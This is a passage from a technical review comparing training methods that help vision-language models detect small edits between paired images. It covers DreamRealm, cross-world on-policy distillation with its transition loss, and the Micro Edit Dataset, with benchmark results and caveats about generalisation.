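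The second row used ordinary fine-tuning instead of the matrix loss, so it differs from the rows below it in both training data and loss. Another experiment measured the two effects separately. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full set scored 74.7% on HallusionBench, 12.5 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the originals alone. The matrix loss added another 5.4 points. On the same data, DPO scored 69.1%, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored 75.4%. Removing picture contrast from the matrix loss lowered its score to 76.6%, and removing answer contrast lowered it to 75.2%.

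### Matching how a teacher's prediction shifts

DreamRealm trains the model on which answer belongs to which picture. Cross-world on-policy distillation (CW-OPD), the method in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, instead trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities, including how they change between the two pictures. In the main experiments, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that also receives a short hint about the answer.

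The student model generates a response to the original image, A. At each token, the student and the teacher each compute next-token probabilities twice, once with A and once with the edited image, B. The preceding tokens are the same in all four cases, so any difference between a model's probabilities with A and with B comes from the image.

The first part of the loss measures how far the student is from the teacher on each picture separately. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The second part, the transition loss, compares how the two models respond to the edit. For each possible next token, the program divides its probability with picture A by its probability with picture B, then rescales these ratios to add up to one:

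r_S ∝ p_S(A) / p_S(B)

r_T ∝ p_T(A) / p_T(B)

transition loss = KL(r_S ‖ r_T), averaged over the response.

Suppose an editor has replaced a man's umbrella in picture A with a newspaper in picture B, and "umbrella" and "newspaper" are the only two possible tokens. The teacher gives "umbrella" 90% with picture A and 20% with picture B, so its ratios are 4.5 for "umbrella" and 0.125 for "newspaper", which rescale to 97% and 3%. The student gives "umbrella" 70% with A and 60% with B, so its ratios rescale to 61% and 39%. The transition loss is 0.76. It would be 1.13 for a student that ignored the edit and zero for one whose ratios matched the teacher's.

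Using ratios cancels errors common to both pictures. If the teacher overrates "umbrella" by the same factor whichever picture it sees, its rescaled ratios don't change. To test this, the researchers distorted the teacher's outputs in the same way for both pictures. At the strongest setting, pair accuracy on CW-Bench fell from 65.8% to 64.0% with the transition loss and from 59.1% to 47.0% without it. When they distorted the outputs for the two pictures in opposite directions, accuracy fell further with the transition loss, to 55.2%, than without it, to 56.0%.

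The ratios are also flawed because they ignore how probable a token was to begin with. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has changed a thousandfold, although the model would still almost never produce it. Reusing the response written for picture A with picture B causes another problem. If the response begins "He is holding an", the grammar favours "umbrella" over "newspaper" whatever picture B shows.

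The team trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,365 pairs from CW-Bench and tested it on the other 594:

| Training | Originals right | Edited right | Pair accuracy | Average on seven ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 79.5% | 47.6% | 77.3 |
| Self-distillation on originals | 74.8% | 80.0% | 60.6% | 79.8 |
| Both pictures, no transition loss | 72.7% | 81.3% | 59.1% | 79.4 |
| Both pictures, with transition loss | 78.1% | 82.8% | 65.8% | 81.0 |

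Self-distillation on the original pictures alone produced 13 of the 18 points gained in pair accuracy. Adding the edited pictures without the transition loss gave no further improvement, but adding both raised pair accuracy 5.2 points above self-distillation. The benefit of CW-OPD depends heavily on the teacher. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, CW-OPD reached only 55.4%, compared with 49.5% for standard distillation and 54.3% for the best competing method.

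### Better use of evidence or familiarity with the editor

The same planner, editor and verifier produced CW-Bench's training and test pairs, and the questions in both come from the same collections. A model could therefore improve on the test pairs by learning what this editor's output looks like, for example that the object with the smoothest texture tends to be the answer, which would not help it with unedited photographs.

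This is probably not the main reason for CW-OPD's gains, because the gains would then be largest on the edited pictures. The full method removed 42% of the untrained model's errors on the originals but only 16% on the edited pictures. A more likely reason is familiarity with the kinds of question in these collections, since self-distillation without any edited pictures raised the score on the originals by 12.8 points.

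Pair accuracy rose mainly because the model answered more single pictures correctly. After the full training, pair accuracy (65.8%) was close to the product of the two single-picture accuracies (64.7%), as it had been before training.

CW-Bench's control questions, which are unrelated to the edit, provide better evidence of selective behaviour. Self-distillation raised the model's pass rate on these pairs from 59.9% to 66.5%, and CW-OPD raised it to 73.6%. A model that had only learned to change its answer whenever a picture looked edited would have done worse.

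*Hallucination at a Glance* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Micro Edit Dataset (MED), which has more than 50,000 examples made with a Gemini image editor, and trains four small models to describe the difference between two pictures. The paper describes a penalty that keeps the model's internal representations of the two pictures close together, but the training loss it prints does not include this penalty. Such a penalty seems at odds with learning to tell the pictures apart.

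On 165 test questions from the same pipeline, the four models improved by 6 to 12 points. Bai and colleagues also tested them on 35 pairs of natural images from MMVP. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 24 correct answers to 26, Qwen2-VL-7B stayed at 29, and the other two models each gained four. The average gain was 7 points, compared with 9 on the edited pairs. This is evidence that the improvement isn't solely an effect of the image editor, but 35 pairs are few, and the models had been trained on the same kind of question.

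Cui and colleagues' MMVP results are stronger because they cover all 150 pairs and come from ordinary questions about single pictures. Without this training, Qwen3.5-9B got 95 pairs right. Training on the originals alone gave 94, random edits gave 104 and the full set gave 112. Since even random edits helped, and the test pictures did not come from the editor used in training, the model probably learned something general about small visual differences. The other two models trained on their own errors gained only five pairs each.

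Gains on broader benchmarks are smaller and less consistent. On CV-Bench-2D, DreamRealm changed the three models' scores by +0.7, +0.6 and −1.0 points. The edits also contribute little to some large improvements. The share of Qwen3.5-9B's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 30.3% to 8.7% after training on the full set, and to 11.0% after training on the originals alone.

CW-OPD beat self-distillation by 5.2 points in pair accuracy on CW-Bench but by 1.2 points on average across seven ordinary benchmarks. The 1.2-point lead is uncertain because the paper reports two different averages, 79.4 and 77.7, for training on both pictures without the transition loss, and the 1.7-point difference between them is larger than the lead.

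Results for the same training data can also differ between teams. Bai and colleagues report that MED raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on seven standard measures from 55.5 to 58.5 and its counting score by 9 points. When Cui and colleagues reproduced the training to compare it with their own method, the model improved from 61.3% to 63.2% on HallusionBench but fell from 85.2% to 82.0% on AMBER and from 75.4% to 69.3% on CV-Bench-2D. Cui and colleagues may have tuned MED less carefully than Bai and colleagues did.
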